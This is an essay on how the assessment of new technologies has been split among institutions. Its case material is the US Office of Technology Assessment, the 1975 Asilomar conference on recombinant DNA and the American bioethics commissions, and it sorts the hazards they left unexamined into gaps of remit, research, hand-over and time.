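# Institutional fragmentation in technology foresight, and whether AI risk assessment repeats it

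## What is early technology assessment, and who does it?

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions about it. Those effects tend to cross the boundaries between the bodies that study them. *Assessing technological innovations* (Heyen, Friedewald and colleagues, 2022) describes a German study of solar energy from the 1980s that had to trace consequences for the energy supply, the economy, the environment, safety, society, legislation and the military. Few public bodies work in all seven areas. An energy ministry employs people who understand power supply, and an environment agency employs people who understand land and water, but neither has much reason to consider military consequences.

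When genetics, the internet and nanotechnology were new, science academies, bioethics councils, parliamentary bodies and temporary commissions split the job of judging their consequences. Government institutes, the companies that build the systems, independent evaluators, campaign groups and international panels now split the same job for artificial intelligence. When the job is split, a hazard can go unexamined because it falls outside every assessor's remit. It can also go unexamined for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of money or data, and distinguishing these causes requires some vocabulary.

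The argument for assessing a technology early is that it is easier to control then. *Technology Assessment 2.0* (Lin 2011) quotes David Collingridge's 1980 observation that by the time a technology has spread enough for its unwanted social consequences to show, it "is no longer easily controlled". Courts act even later. Heyen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Harold Green, who argued in 1967 that judge-made law arrives only after someone has demonstrated the potential for injury, and usually long after. But early assessors have little evidence to work from. One German team "predicted" the effects of mass car ownership in West Germany between 1953 and 1973 very accurately, but it worked after the fact. It also used the United States of 1919 to 1939 as a guide, and no such precedent exists for a technology that is new everywhere.

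### Assessment, foresight and risk

The OECD's *Nine Technology Assessment Case Studies* (2023) describes technology assessment as an evidence-based process for identifying the societal, economic, environmental and legal consequences of new technologies. In the broad sense, assessment is part of technology foresight, the effort to anticipate how a technology will develop and what effects it may have. Specialists often separate the two. *Technology Foresight and Technology Assessment for Sustainable Development*, a United Nations report by Plekhanov and Lim (2025), treats them as distinct disciplines with separate communities. It describes classic assessment as studying a particular application to inform a near-term decision, and foresight as studying a broad class of technologies to inform long-range strategy, but adds that the two increasingly overlap.

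Risk assessment is narrower than technology assessment. It estimates the likelihood and severity of a harm that somebody has already identified, such as liver damage from a solvent. Technology assessment also has to ask which harms to consider, and it weighs benefits and alternatives. A field can therefore have many competent risk assessments and still miss a hazard that nobody has identified. Technology assessment can also become narrower in practice. Heyen and colleagues report that health technology assessment, a specialised branch that grew out of the same American work, concentrates on a treatment's effectiveness, safety and cost, and seldom addresses ethical and social questions.

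### When a division of work becomes fragmentation

Every assessor has a remit, meaning the questions that its founders or clients ask or allow it to examine. Assessment is fragmented when it is divided among bodies with separate remits and nobody is responsible for the whole. Hospitals routinely divide one patient's care among a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a pharmacist, and this is not fragmentation as long as some doctor is responsible for the patient. As a rough test, assessment is fragmented if an important hazard could go unexamined and nobody would be at fault, because examining it was nobody's job.

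Useful plurality means that several bodies examine the same question independently, so that one can catch another's mistakes. This looks like duplication in a budget, and people have argued for decades over whether it is worth the cost.

The scientists who first designed a technology assessment office for the American government wanted to keep assessment plural but make it less fragmented. In *Technology* (1969), the National Academy of Sciences reported to a committee of the House of Representatives that some kind of assessment already took place throughout industry and government. *Approaches and Recommendations*, the report's chapter of proposals, criticised specialised organisations for carrying on "fragmented assessment activities" with relatively little communication between them. It added that they tended to confuse promoting a technology with regulating it and with evaluating it.

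The Academy's panel nevertheless rejected a single central assessor. It argued that no one body could have the expertise for every problem, and that no government body would stay open-minded without continual outside criticism. It complained that the existing system relied too often on one assessor per question, so that a partial view became dominant. The panel proposed a network, with a new body that would review how other agencies made their assessments, run an information centre on who was studying what, and publish yearly priorities that took account of neglected problems. That body would have the power "to study and to recommend but not to act", because the panel thought it would lose its neutrality if it could approve or forbid technologies.

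An office formally responsible for the full range of issues can still end up studying them separately, for lack of staff or time. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the White House science office usually examined one issue, such as energy or space, in isolation and seldom studied how these issues affected one another. The White House staff thought that more comprehensive planning was not feasible if they were to remain effective in their position.

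### Four older kinds of assessor

Four kinds of institution did most of the public assessment of new technologies before AI. The table shows the usual pattern for each, though individual institutions depart from it.

| Kind | Who sets the question | Who sits on it | What it produces | How long it lasts | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science academy | A government department or legislature, sometimes the academy | Experts on a panel for that study | A consensus report, often with recommendations | The academy is permanent; the panel ends with its report | Usually not |
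| Bioethics council | The government or parliament behind it, often the council itself | Doctors, scientists, lawyers, philosophers, sometimes clergy | Opinions and reports on moral questions | Some are permanent; others end with the government of the day | Usually not |
| Parliamentary office or committee | Legislators, through committees or a board | Professional staff with outside advisers, or legislators themselves | Studies and policy options | As long as parliament pays for it | Usually not |
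| Temporary commission | The government or parliament that creates it | Experts, often with legislators or interest groups | A final report with recommendations | Months to a few years | Only if its founding terms require it |

The obligations in the last column are mostly one-sided. In the 1863 charter, which the Congressional Research Service quotes in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Congress required the National Academy of Sciences to investigate and report on any scientific subject whenever a government department called on it. The quoted passage does not require the department to do anything with the answer.

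The 1969 report is a fairly typical academy study. Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on science, asked for it. The Academy assembled a panel of seventeen under the Harvard scientist Harvey Brooks, including the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, the historian Melvin Kranzberg and two men from industry. The panel worked towards a consensus, though one member, Morris Tanenbaum of Western Electric, added a separate statement, and a standing committee of the Academy reviewed the text. The panel had planned to work from past cases and ask how people might have assessed earlier technologies better. It dropped this plan because technologies and their effects varied too much for any manageable set of cases to represent the rest, an objection that also applies to reasoning from three old technologies to a new one.

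Bioethics councils exist because medicine and biology raise questions that measurement cannot settle, such as what a doctor may do with an embryo or who may see a patient's genetic record. They consider a broad range of moral questions, but they are poorly placed to find an unknown physical hazard because they run no experiments and depend on other people's science. France has had a permanent national ethics committee since 1983, while American presidents have tended to appoint their own temporary councils.

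A temporary commission suits a dispute that has become too big for the ordinary committees. The German parliament, the Bundestag, uses Enquete commissions for this, which are made up of legislators and outside experts. According to Heyen and colleagues, two of these commissions, the first starting in 1985, considered whether the parliament should have a technology assessment office. Members agreed quite quickly that they wanted one but argued until 1989 about its form, and the office opened in 1990. These commissions led to a permanent body, but most temporary commissions leave only a report, and nobody is then responsible for checking whether the facts have changed.

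In practice, these kinds overlap. The OECD case studies include work by a permanent assessment institute inside the Austrian Academy of Sciences, an advisory committee at the US National Institutes of Health, and GAO, which now has a technology assessment team.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the world's first technology assessment institution and the model for many later ones. It grew out of a contest over expertise between Congress and the executive branch. In the 1960s, Congress voted on large scientific programmes with few scientific advisers of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in a 1963 speech, reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, that committees too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Congress declared in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*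 that its existing arrangements did not provide adequate, timely and independent information on the potential effects of technology.

The Act required OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The office was to establish cause and effect where possible, compare alternative ways of reaching the same goal, and identify where more research was needed. Congress gave it a broad remit that covered physical, biological, economic, social and political effects.

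However, Congress left out the Academy panel's proposal for a body that would review other agencies' assessments. The Act does not include this among OTA's functions. OTA had to keep in touch with the National Science Foundation to avoid needless overlap, and name in its annual report the technologies that needed study. Neither task made it responsible for assessment across the federal government, so it became another assessor, though one with an exceptionally broad mandate.

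A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and the director sat on it without a vote. According to a flow chart in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a study started with conversations between OTA and committee staff, before any formal request. A committee chairman then made the request, either alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board and the director could also start a study. OTA staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could say anything useful, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director then submitted a proposal to the board, which decided whether to approve it.

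For each major study, OTA then recruited an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, the panel met two or three times, suggested approaches and criticised drafts. OTA wanted disagreement on these panels and did not seek consensus. The staff wrote the report and were responsible for its conclusions. *Office of Technology Assessment Health Program*, a retrospective on one of its divisions, argues that staff control made the reports better because the staff knew how Congress worked. The Act barred OTA from running laboratories, so it drew on contractors' analyses, surveys, site visits and workshops. Executive agencies had to supply information when OTA asked for it.

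At the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), staff and outside reviewers went over each draft, the director approved it, and the board authorised its release. The requesting committee received the full report and every member of Congress received a summary before the report became public. Graves and Schuman (2020) report in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that the average study took 18 months and that OTA at its peak had around 140 full-time employees and a budget of $22 million a year. (Figures of about 200 staff include contractors.) OTA set out options and left the choice to legislators, whereas Academy panels usually sought agreement on what should happen.

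OTA's work was careful, but it had limits that affect which hazards such an office will find. Ordinary members of Congress could not commission a study, and most requests came from committee leaders, so the agenda leaned towards matters that already belonged to some committee. If a hazard fell outside every committee's territory, the board or the director had to take it up, and OTA already had more requests than it could accept. To avoid duplication, OTA also exchanged reports on work in progress with three other congressional agencies every two weeks. Such reports make duplication easy to spot, but someone would have to compare them with the hazards themselves to find what every agency had missed.

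Under the Act, Congress was to use OTA's information "whenever appropriate, as one factor" in its deliberations, but it did not have to respond to reports. Critics said that OTA's studies came too slowly for legislation and that the office was inconsistent in identifying ethical and social implications, though its broad remit allowed it to identify them. OTA had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents by the time Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

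European parliaments adopted the idea in different forms. The German office, founded in 1990, followed OTA's example. France's parliamentary office consists of legislators, who write its reports themselves. The Netherlands has the Rathenau Instituut, and the European Parliament has a panel for science and technology options. A European Technology Assessment Group has also carried out studies for that parliament (Hennen, Hahn and colleagues, 2023, *Technology Assessment in a Globalized World*). From the 1980s, after public disputes over nuclear power and genetic engineering, European assessors increasingly involved citizens and affected groups in work that OTA had left mainly to experts.

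### Four kinds of gap

A hazard can go unexamined or neglected in several different ways. For example, growers in a country might start using a new spray that keeps fruit fresh for a month.

- A gap in remit is a hazard that lies outside what every existing body is asked to examine. The food agency tests whether the fruit is safe to eat and the labour inspectorate checks on the packers, but no agency has the job of examining the rinse water that runs into the rivers.
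- A gap in research is a hazard that falls within some body's remit but that nobody studies. The environment agency is responsible for the rivers and has never paid for a test of the spray.
- A gap in hand-over is a hazard that somebody does study, but whose findings reach nobody able and obliged to act. A university team shows that the spray kills fish and publishes the result in a journal that no regulator has to read.
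- A gap in time is a period in which the responsible body does not yet exist, has lapsed or has closed. The spray goes on sale a year after the government dissolves its pesticide commission and two years before a successor opens.

One hazard can pass through several of these in turn, and the remedies differ. For example, an agency that has no money for tests still can't run them if its remit is widened, and funding more research doesn't help when findings stay in journals.

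The kinds of gap also differ in how strongly they count against dividing the work. A gap in remit is the most direct evidence of fragmentation, since it exists only where something falls outside every body's remit. A gap in research can open even when a single team has the entire subject to itself. The German solar study had one large and varied team, more than two years and a brief that ran from household energy to military effects, and the team still had to leave questions unanswered. Its members recorded their doubts as they worked. In the tally that Heyen and colleagues reproduce, 47 of the 137 critical notes concerned missing data, methods or knowledge, 45 concerned limits of time and budget, and 20 concerned the limits of forecasting itself.

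## How was the early assessment of genetics divided, and what did it leave out?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join a stretch of DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, making what they called recombinant DNA. They usually copied it by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and this choice of host caused the first alarm. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

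*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes what followed in detail. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981 and set its rules on gene splicing, so he is partly describing his own work. By the summer of 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing much easier. Biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard about it one day and voted the next morning to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who chose a handful of colleagues and met them for a single day in April 1974.

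### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar conference

Berg's group published a letter in July 1974 with four requests. They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists to think carefully before splicing animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the director of NIH to appoint a committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines. Finally, they called for an international meeting of the scientists involved, to be held early in 1975.

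Much of the later division of work followed from these requests. A committee at NIH and a meeting of molecular biologists would deal with the danger from new organisms, but the signatories proposed no one to address the other questions gene splicing raised. They probably did not think of the letter as a plan for assessing genetics as a whole, since they were answering a request about hazardous experiments.

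About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some 90 were American, and Berg had the final say on the invitations. Sixteen journalists came too, on condition that they filed nothing until the end. The scientists agreed that most of the research should restart, with containment as strong as the estimated risk required. A corrected draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels:

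- Minimal risk: laboratory coats, and no eating, drinking or smoking at the bench.
- Low risk: also no sucking of liquids into pipettes by mouth, which was then a common habit, and safety cabinets for work that throws up a mist.
- Moderate risk: also gloves, filters on vacuum lines and negative air pressure, which stops air from leaking out of the room.
- High risk: airlocks, a change of clothes, showers on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste.

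The scientists put even more trust in biological containment, which means using bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also ruled out some experiments for the time being, including splicing DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose product might be harmful.

They had little evidence for these grades. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience with them. The experiments that might have settled the matter were often the ones suspected of being dangerous. On the last day Berg called a vote on the organisers' provisional statement, and only four or five people opposed it. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting the next day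 and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### What the organisers kept off the agenda

David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the organisers, opened the conference by saying that it would not discuss the use of the new techniques to engineer human beings or their use in weapons. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) collects the organisers' reasons. Baltimore thought that human engineering was so bound up with values and politics that it would obscure the technical discussion. Berg recalled forty years later that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. He also said that it had seemed better to deal with the immediate problem than to take on "ethics with a capital E" at the same time. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) adds that weapons were left out because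 the recent Biological Weapons Convention had apparently dealt with them.

Critics have suspected other motives. Susan Wright, who has written a history of the early regulation of genetic engineering, calls the conference "an inherently political event" in an email quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now. She argues that it was meant to support an earlier decision to have NIH develop voluntary safety controls. She says the organisers had to exclude the most fundamental questions, about future military, industrial and medical uses, because these would have cast doubt on the arrangement itself.

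The historian Charles Weiner objected more to the scope of the Asilomar conference than to its organizers' motives. Scientists had discussed human genetic engineering at their own meetings since the war, but Asilomar left it out. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) quotes him as saying that the focus was "on the means, not the ends". Stevens and Newman, who are critics of commercial biotechnology, also quote Baltimore telling an MIT audience in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". His remark supports Wright's interpretation and dates from the time, whereas Berg gave his explanation from memory decades later. The two explanations are compatible, though, since a narrow question could be both easier to answer and more convenient for the people answering it.

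The conference also didn't discuss money, although scientists from several large companies attended. According to Cobb, Berg had been horrified to discover a few weeks earlier that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly filed for a patent on a key splicing technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

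Berg and Baltimore have a good defence of the narrow agenda. They told Grace that the conference's success depended greatly on keeping to scientific issues, and that the same kind of meeting would not suit a non-scientific dispute such as the one over stem cells. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports that when participants met again in 2000 with historians, ethicists and officials, most of them concluded that the 1975 meeting had worked only because its organisers had restricted it to safety. That meeting took three and a half days to produce rules that a funding agency could apply at once, and a debate on eugenics or war would be unlikely to have ended so quickly.

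But this defence assumes that somebody else will take the remaining questions, and the Asilomar scientists did not pass them to anyone. The French government also divided the assessment, but it gave the ethical problems to a specific group. Fredrickson reports that it responded to the 1974 letter by forming two committees, one for those problems and one of fifteen experts who later set safety limits.

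The defence also doesn't cover the release of engineered organisms into fields and rivers, which is largely a scientific question. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* against using Asilomar as the model for gene editing, argues that the scientists did not consider deliberate release because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably. Ecologists might have helped, and Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view".

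The essay goes too far, however, when it claims that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never entered the discussion. In the *Summary Statement*, the organisers treated large cultures as riskier than small ones and warned that later use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. They wrote that biologists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive in nature, and they gave research on this high priority. They noted that molecular biologists did not generally do such research, so others with the right skills would have to join in, but the organisers had no power to assign the work.

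### Who took which part

Laboratory safety went to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, lists fifteen early members, all scientists or doctors, eleven of whom had been at Asilomar. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the Asilomar scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". In 1976 the committee gained a professor of government and a bioethicist. A separate group advising the NIH director that year included a judge, a consumer advocate, a student and a laboratory technician. The discussion was still mainly about how to do the experiments safely.

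The guidelines NIH issued in 1976 bound researchers it funded but were voluntary for companies. Many people expected companies to ignore them. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation, and Grace adds that companies complied more rigorously than most universities because they had strong incentives and more money for safety. This gap in the committee's remit seems to have done little harm, although the evidence comes largely from people who helped create the system.

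NIH was also paying for much of the research that it now regulated, a mix of roles that the Academy's panel had criticised in 1969. Still, the system handled the question it addressed well. It began with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence arrived. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut germ, and the first substantial relaxation came at the end of 1978. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* reports no known case of disease from a recombinant microbe, despite very wide use. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) take the history of these first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

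A temporary ethics body, the President's Commission, took up the engineering of human beings in *Splicing Life* (1982), seven years after Baltimore had excluded the subject. American governments have created and closed a series of such bodies since the 1970s. The commission saw a genetic change confined to one patient's body as similar to other medical treatment, and a change that children would inherit as a much harder case. NIH's advisory committee later began reviewing gene therapy in patients, and by 1990 it was considering an experiment that put a marker gene into people with cancer. In 1995 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, the Academy's medical counterpart, reviewed the temporary ethics bodies in the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*. It judged the President's Commission effective overall and noted that its subjects had concerned several agencies.

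The genetics reports of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) extended well beyond the laboratory. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) covered microbes, plants and animals, and *Human Gene Therapy* (1984) covered patients. *Field-Testing Engineered Organisms* (1988) dealt with the release of engineered organisms, and *Patenting Life* (1989) with ownership. Together they covered most of what Asilomar had left out, apart from weapons. But Congress did not have to respond to OTA's reports, so filling these gaps in research did not ensure that anyone would act on the findings.

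In 1986 the Reagan administration divided responsibility for biotechnology products by adopting the Coordinated Framework, which spread their regulation across existing laws. Broadly, the Food and Drug Administration regulated foods and medicines, the Department of Agriculture regulated crops and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides and many engineered microbes. The principle was to regulate the product rather than the process that made it, so an engineered tomato would face the same kind of questions as any other tomato.

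This approach was practical because each agency already had staff, legal powers and experience with its own class of product. *CRISPR Democracy* connects it to Asilomar, where the scientists had also seen the risk in what might escape from research and left the research itself largely alone. The disadvantage is that some questions concern more than one product. For example, it is hard to consider whether a country's farming will come to depend on a few companies' seeds while reviewing a single seed.

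The administration did provide for coordination through a Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee of five federal agencies, also dating from 1986. By the time Fredrickson was writing, a few years later, the Environmental Protection Agency had said it would not attend again until the others agreed to reform the committee. The committee could therefore do little to coordinate the agency with the most direct interest in the environment. *CRISPR Democracy* notes that activists had to sue before the government would comply with existing legal duties on engineered crops, such as preparing an environmental impact statement.

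The remaining questions of ethics, law and social effects went to the Human Genome Project, the public effort, begun in 1990, to read all of human DNA. Its first director was James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA and had voted against the Asilomar statement. He set aside part of the project's money for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. *CRISPR Democracy* calls this a defensive move, and Watson more or less agreed, saying that without such a programme people might take him for "a closet eugenicist".

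The programme paid ethicists, lawyers, social scientists and health workers to study what genetic knowledge might do to people. For instance, an employer might refuse to hire someone who carried a gene for a late-onset disease, or an insurer might refuse to cover them. The funding let many scholars examine questions that Asilomar had set aside. But in 1995 the Institute of Medicine's committee found that the programme's working group "has not developed an effective mechanism" for turning this work into public policy. The committee suggested a national commission on human genetics that would span the agencies, because privacy, discrimination and eugenics were national questions that did not belong to any single agency.

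The same committee dropped the word "anticipating" from its task because it judged that people could not have predicted most of the ethical dilemmas raised by past technologies. That may be right in general, but it does not excuse the main omissions in genetics, because scientists had named human engineering and biological weapons before the conference began and then decided not to discuss them.

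### Which gaps closed, and how late

The table groups the omissions by the kind of gap each left in the United States. "Taken up" means that a body examined the subject, not necessarily that it solved the problem.

| Left out in 1975 | Kind of gap | Who took it up, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering of people | Remit | President's Commission, 1982; later NIH's advisory committee, for gene therapy |
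| Privacy and genetic discrimination | Remit, then hand-over | The genome project's ethics programme, from 1990 |
| Release into the environment | Research | Federal agencies, under the 1986 framework; OTA, 1988 |
| Company laboratories | Remit | Companies followed NIH's rules voluntarily; product laws applied from 1986 |
| Patents | Remit | OTA, 1989 |
| Biological weapons | Remit | A National Academies committee, in the early 2000s |

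The gap on human engineering closed most quickly, after seven years. The gap on genetic discrimination took much longer. Researchers were studying such discrimination from 1990, but Congress did not forbid health insurers and employers to discriminate on genetic grounds until 2008. The Institute of Medicine's committee complained that the country also lacked an effective national forum for such questions after the President's Commission ended in 1983, just as genetics was moving into medicine.

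Of the omitted subjects, biological weapons took the longest to get attention. They are also the hardest omission to classify, because a treaty nominally covered them already. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, came into force in 1975, the year of the conference. But it has no effective means of verifying that states comply, and it was never meant to cover individuals or terrorist groups. The Soviet Union, one of its original signatories, ran a secret weapons programme from 1972 until at least 1992 that eventually involved more than 60,000 people. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar took part in it. An open discussion in 1975 would probably not have exposed a secret programme, but it could have led biologists to ask how anyone would check that the treaty was working.

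*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* describes a later case in which nobody was responsible for asking about misuse. Australian scientists who wanted to make mice infertile added a gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not endanger humans. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice vaccinated against mousepox. The scientists asked colleagues whether they should publish, and submitted the paper in 2000. The journal's reviewers and editors raised no concern about misuse, and the public argument started only after the paper appeared in 2001. The National Academies committee thought that publishing had been right, partly because the warning would help others prepare defences. But the decision had rested with the scientists, some colleagues and a journal, and none of them had a duty to consider weapons. The committee was reviewing how the United States oversaw such research,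 almost thirty years after Baltimore had taken the subject off the agenda.

The delay may have mattered less than it seems. Baltimore told Grace that natural germs were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, because they had already been tested in nature. The National Academies committee agreed that evolution might be hard to improve on, but thought the new techniques raised the chance of pathogens with greater military use.

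### What came back in 2025

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar", a four-day meeting to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the organisers invited social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous groups as well as biologists, and the programme included several subjects excluded in 1975. According to Cobb, who took part, one of the five themes was biological weapons, another was the release of engineered organisms, and a third covered public involvement and who should control the technology. Participants also discussed newer subjects such as mirror life, microbes built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, against which people might have no defence.

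The meeting did not return to human genetic engineering. Stevens and Newman had complained beforehand that it was missing from the agenda, and Cobb confirms that nobody debated it. By then it was being discussed elsewhere, including at a series of international summits on heritable changes, the most recent in 2023. Nor did participants debate gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, or gain-of-function research, in which virologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The organisers were not to blame for these last two omissions, since they had highlighted gain-of-function research and invited critics of gene drives, but the participants spent their time on other subjects.

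Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against gain-of-function research, thinks people avoided the subject because NIH had backed such work. He points out that the meeting could agree about mirror life, which is perhaps a decade away, but not about altered flu viruses that laboratories have held since 2011. Cobb suggests a more mundane explanation, that the meeting concentrated on commercial technology and gain-of-function research has no commercial use. Under either explanation, the meeting did not examine a subject that was within its remit.

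The broader agenda also made agreement harder, as Berg and Baltimore would have expected. Participants produced 27 "entreaties" instead of a single set of rules, each needing support from only a tenth of those attending. The molecular biologist Richard Roberts, who had attended the 1975 meeting, said he was disappointed not to see a clear agenda. Comparing the two meetings is not quite fair to the later one, though, because the scientists of 1975 had a moratorium to end and a funding agency ready to adopt whatever they decided.

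The participants spent several hours discussing how to measure the environmental risk of releasing engineered organisms. Someone asked whether the Environmental Protection Agency, which had been responsible for part of this question since 1986, already had a framework for measuring that risk, and was told it did not.

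## Did commissions with a broad remit close the gaps in genetics?

One remedy for questions left unexamined between narrow bodies is a commission whose remit covers the whole field. The United States and Britain both tried this for the ethics and effects of modern biology. Congress created its first commission in 1974 and gave a later one a wider remit. Britain set up two commissions after a review in 1998 and 1999 looked for gaps and overlaps.

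### Four American bodies, 1974 to 1989

Senator Walter Mondale proposed a broad national commission in the late 1960s, according to Brian and Cook-Deegan's *What's the Use?* (2017). He wanted it to consider techniques such as human cloning and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which people were starting to discuss. The House of Representatives did not take up the idea. Congress acted only after newspapers reported in 1972 that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years following black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and had withheld penicillin from them. The commission Congress then created had the narrower job of protecting people who take part in research.

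The Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993) compares this commission with three later federal bodies.

| Body | Years | Position and powers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | 1974–78 | In the health department, which had to accept its recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing | Finished its work |
| Ethics Advisory Board | 1978–80 | In the health department, which could not fund IVF research without its review | The department closed it |
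| President's Commission | 1978–83 | Independent; could add topics; agencies had to respond to its recommendations | Its term ran out |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | 1985–89 | Under a board of twelve members of Congress | Expired without issuing a report |

The National Commission had eleven members: five scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists and one person from public affairs. Its strength came from a clause requiring the health department to respond to each recommendation within 180 days. The department could reject a recommendation, but it had to explain why in public, which made the reports harder to ignore. The commission published its first report, on research involving fetuses, in May 1975, and the department had turned it into regulations by July.

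This clause closed the gap in hand-over only while the commission existed to insist on it. After the commission disbanded in 1978, the department began to ignore the duty. It proposed rules for research on people in mental institutions but never completed them, which broke the law. The commission also produced a 568-page study of emerging technologies, the closest it came to Mondale's original question. Brian and Cook-Deegan call it "barely coherent" and say few people know it exists.

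The President's Commission had a much wider remit, which covered medical practice as well as research. Congress gave it seven topics and let it add others. When Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering, he could pass their concerns to the commission, which was free to take them up and produced *Splicing Life*. The commission also chose to study when doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment, and that report was probably its most influential. These two studies are good evidence that a broad remit can close gaps in remit.

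The commission had less success in getting agencies to act. Its law required agencies to respond to its recommendations, but the members deliberately made few specific ones. State legislatures did adopt its definition of death, but its report on genetic screening attracted little attention until the same issues came up again in the 1990s.

The last of the four bodies barely functioned. Congress created the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee in May 1985 and asked it to begin with human genetic engineering, fetal research and the feeding of dying patients. Congressional leaders took almost a year to appoint the board above it, and the board took another two and a half years to appoint the committee's members. The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before its authority was due to expire. It met again in February 1989 to take up human genetic engineering, but the senators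 on the board then split over abortion and could not agree on a chairman. The committee's authority expired that September, before it had reported on human genetic engineering.

### How IVF research lost its review board

The Ethics Advisory Board examined research proposals that raised new ethical problems, while the President's Commission debated general questions. Policymakers missed this difference and thought the two jobs overlapped, so Congress persuaded the health department to divert the board's money to the new commission, although the commission eventually got its funding elsewhere. In 1980 the department closed the board on instructions from the White House science office.

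The regulations still barred the department from funding IVF research until such a board had reviewed it. In 1979 the board had set out conditions for approving this research, but the department never acted on them. Researchers knew that even a good proposal would go unfunded. NIH estimated that they held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987.

Private clinics did not need federal grants and went ahead with IVF. By 1995 it was a standard treatment, but the Institute of Medicine's committee thought it had become one without adequate scientific or ethical groundwork, according to its report *Society's Choices*, published by the National Academies. Closing the board had left a period without a specialised body, which led to a gap in research that lasted for years. Creating a body with a broad remit had contributed to both problems, because people assumed it made the specialised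 board unnecessary.

Abortion politics helped keep the gap open. In 1988 the department promised a new board and published a draft charter, and most commenters were in favour. Officials had not signed the revised charter when the Reagan administration ended, and the first Bush administration did not set up a board either.

The lack of a board also mattered when NIH wanted to transplant tissue from aborted fetuses into people with Parkinson's disease. In 1988 the department suspended funding for such transplants and had NIH appoint a temporary panel. Within months, the panel voted 17 to 4 that funding was acceptable with safeguards, and the NIH director agreed. But nobody was required to follow the panel's advice or explain rejecting it. The health secretary extended the suspension, which lasted until President Clinton lifted it in 1993.

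### The case for a commission above the agencies

*Society's Choices* recommended a new national commission for questions that concerned several federal agencies, such as the privacy of medical records. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought such a commission would have more prestige and independence than an agency's own advisers. It wanted to require agencies to respond to recommendations within a fixed period, such as 180 days, but admitted that officials might ignore the requirement, especially after a commission had closed.

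The committee wanted several bodies to share the work. It strongly recommended restoring the Ethics Advisory Board, or something like it, as a first step, and it wanted hospitals, professional societies and states to do more. Its members disagreed about how broad a national commission should be. Most thought no panel of reasonable size could have expertise in all of bioethics, and that the National Commission had done less well on subjects far from its main one, such as psychosurgery. Others preferred a broad panel of generalists with enough money for staff and specialist papers.

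Most members also wanted the commission to have a limited term, because deadlines had made earlier commissions productive. To avoid another gap in time, they proposed that an existing government office monitor developments between commissions. The office could publish a report every two years and recommend a new commission when a serious problem appeared.

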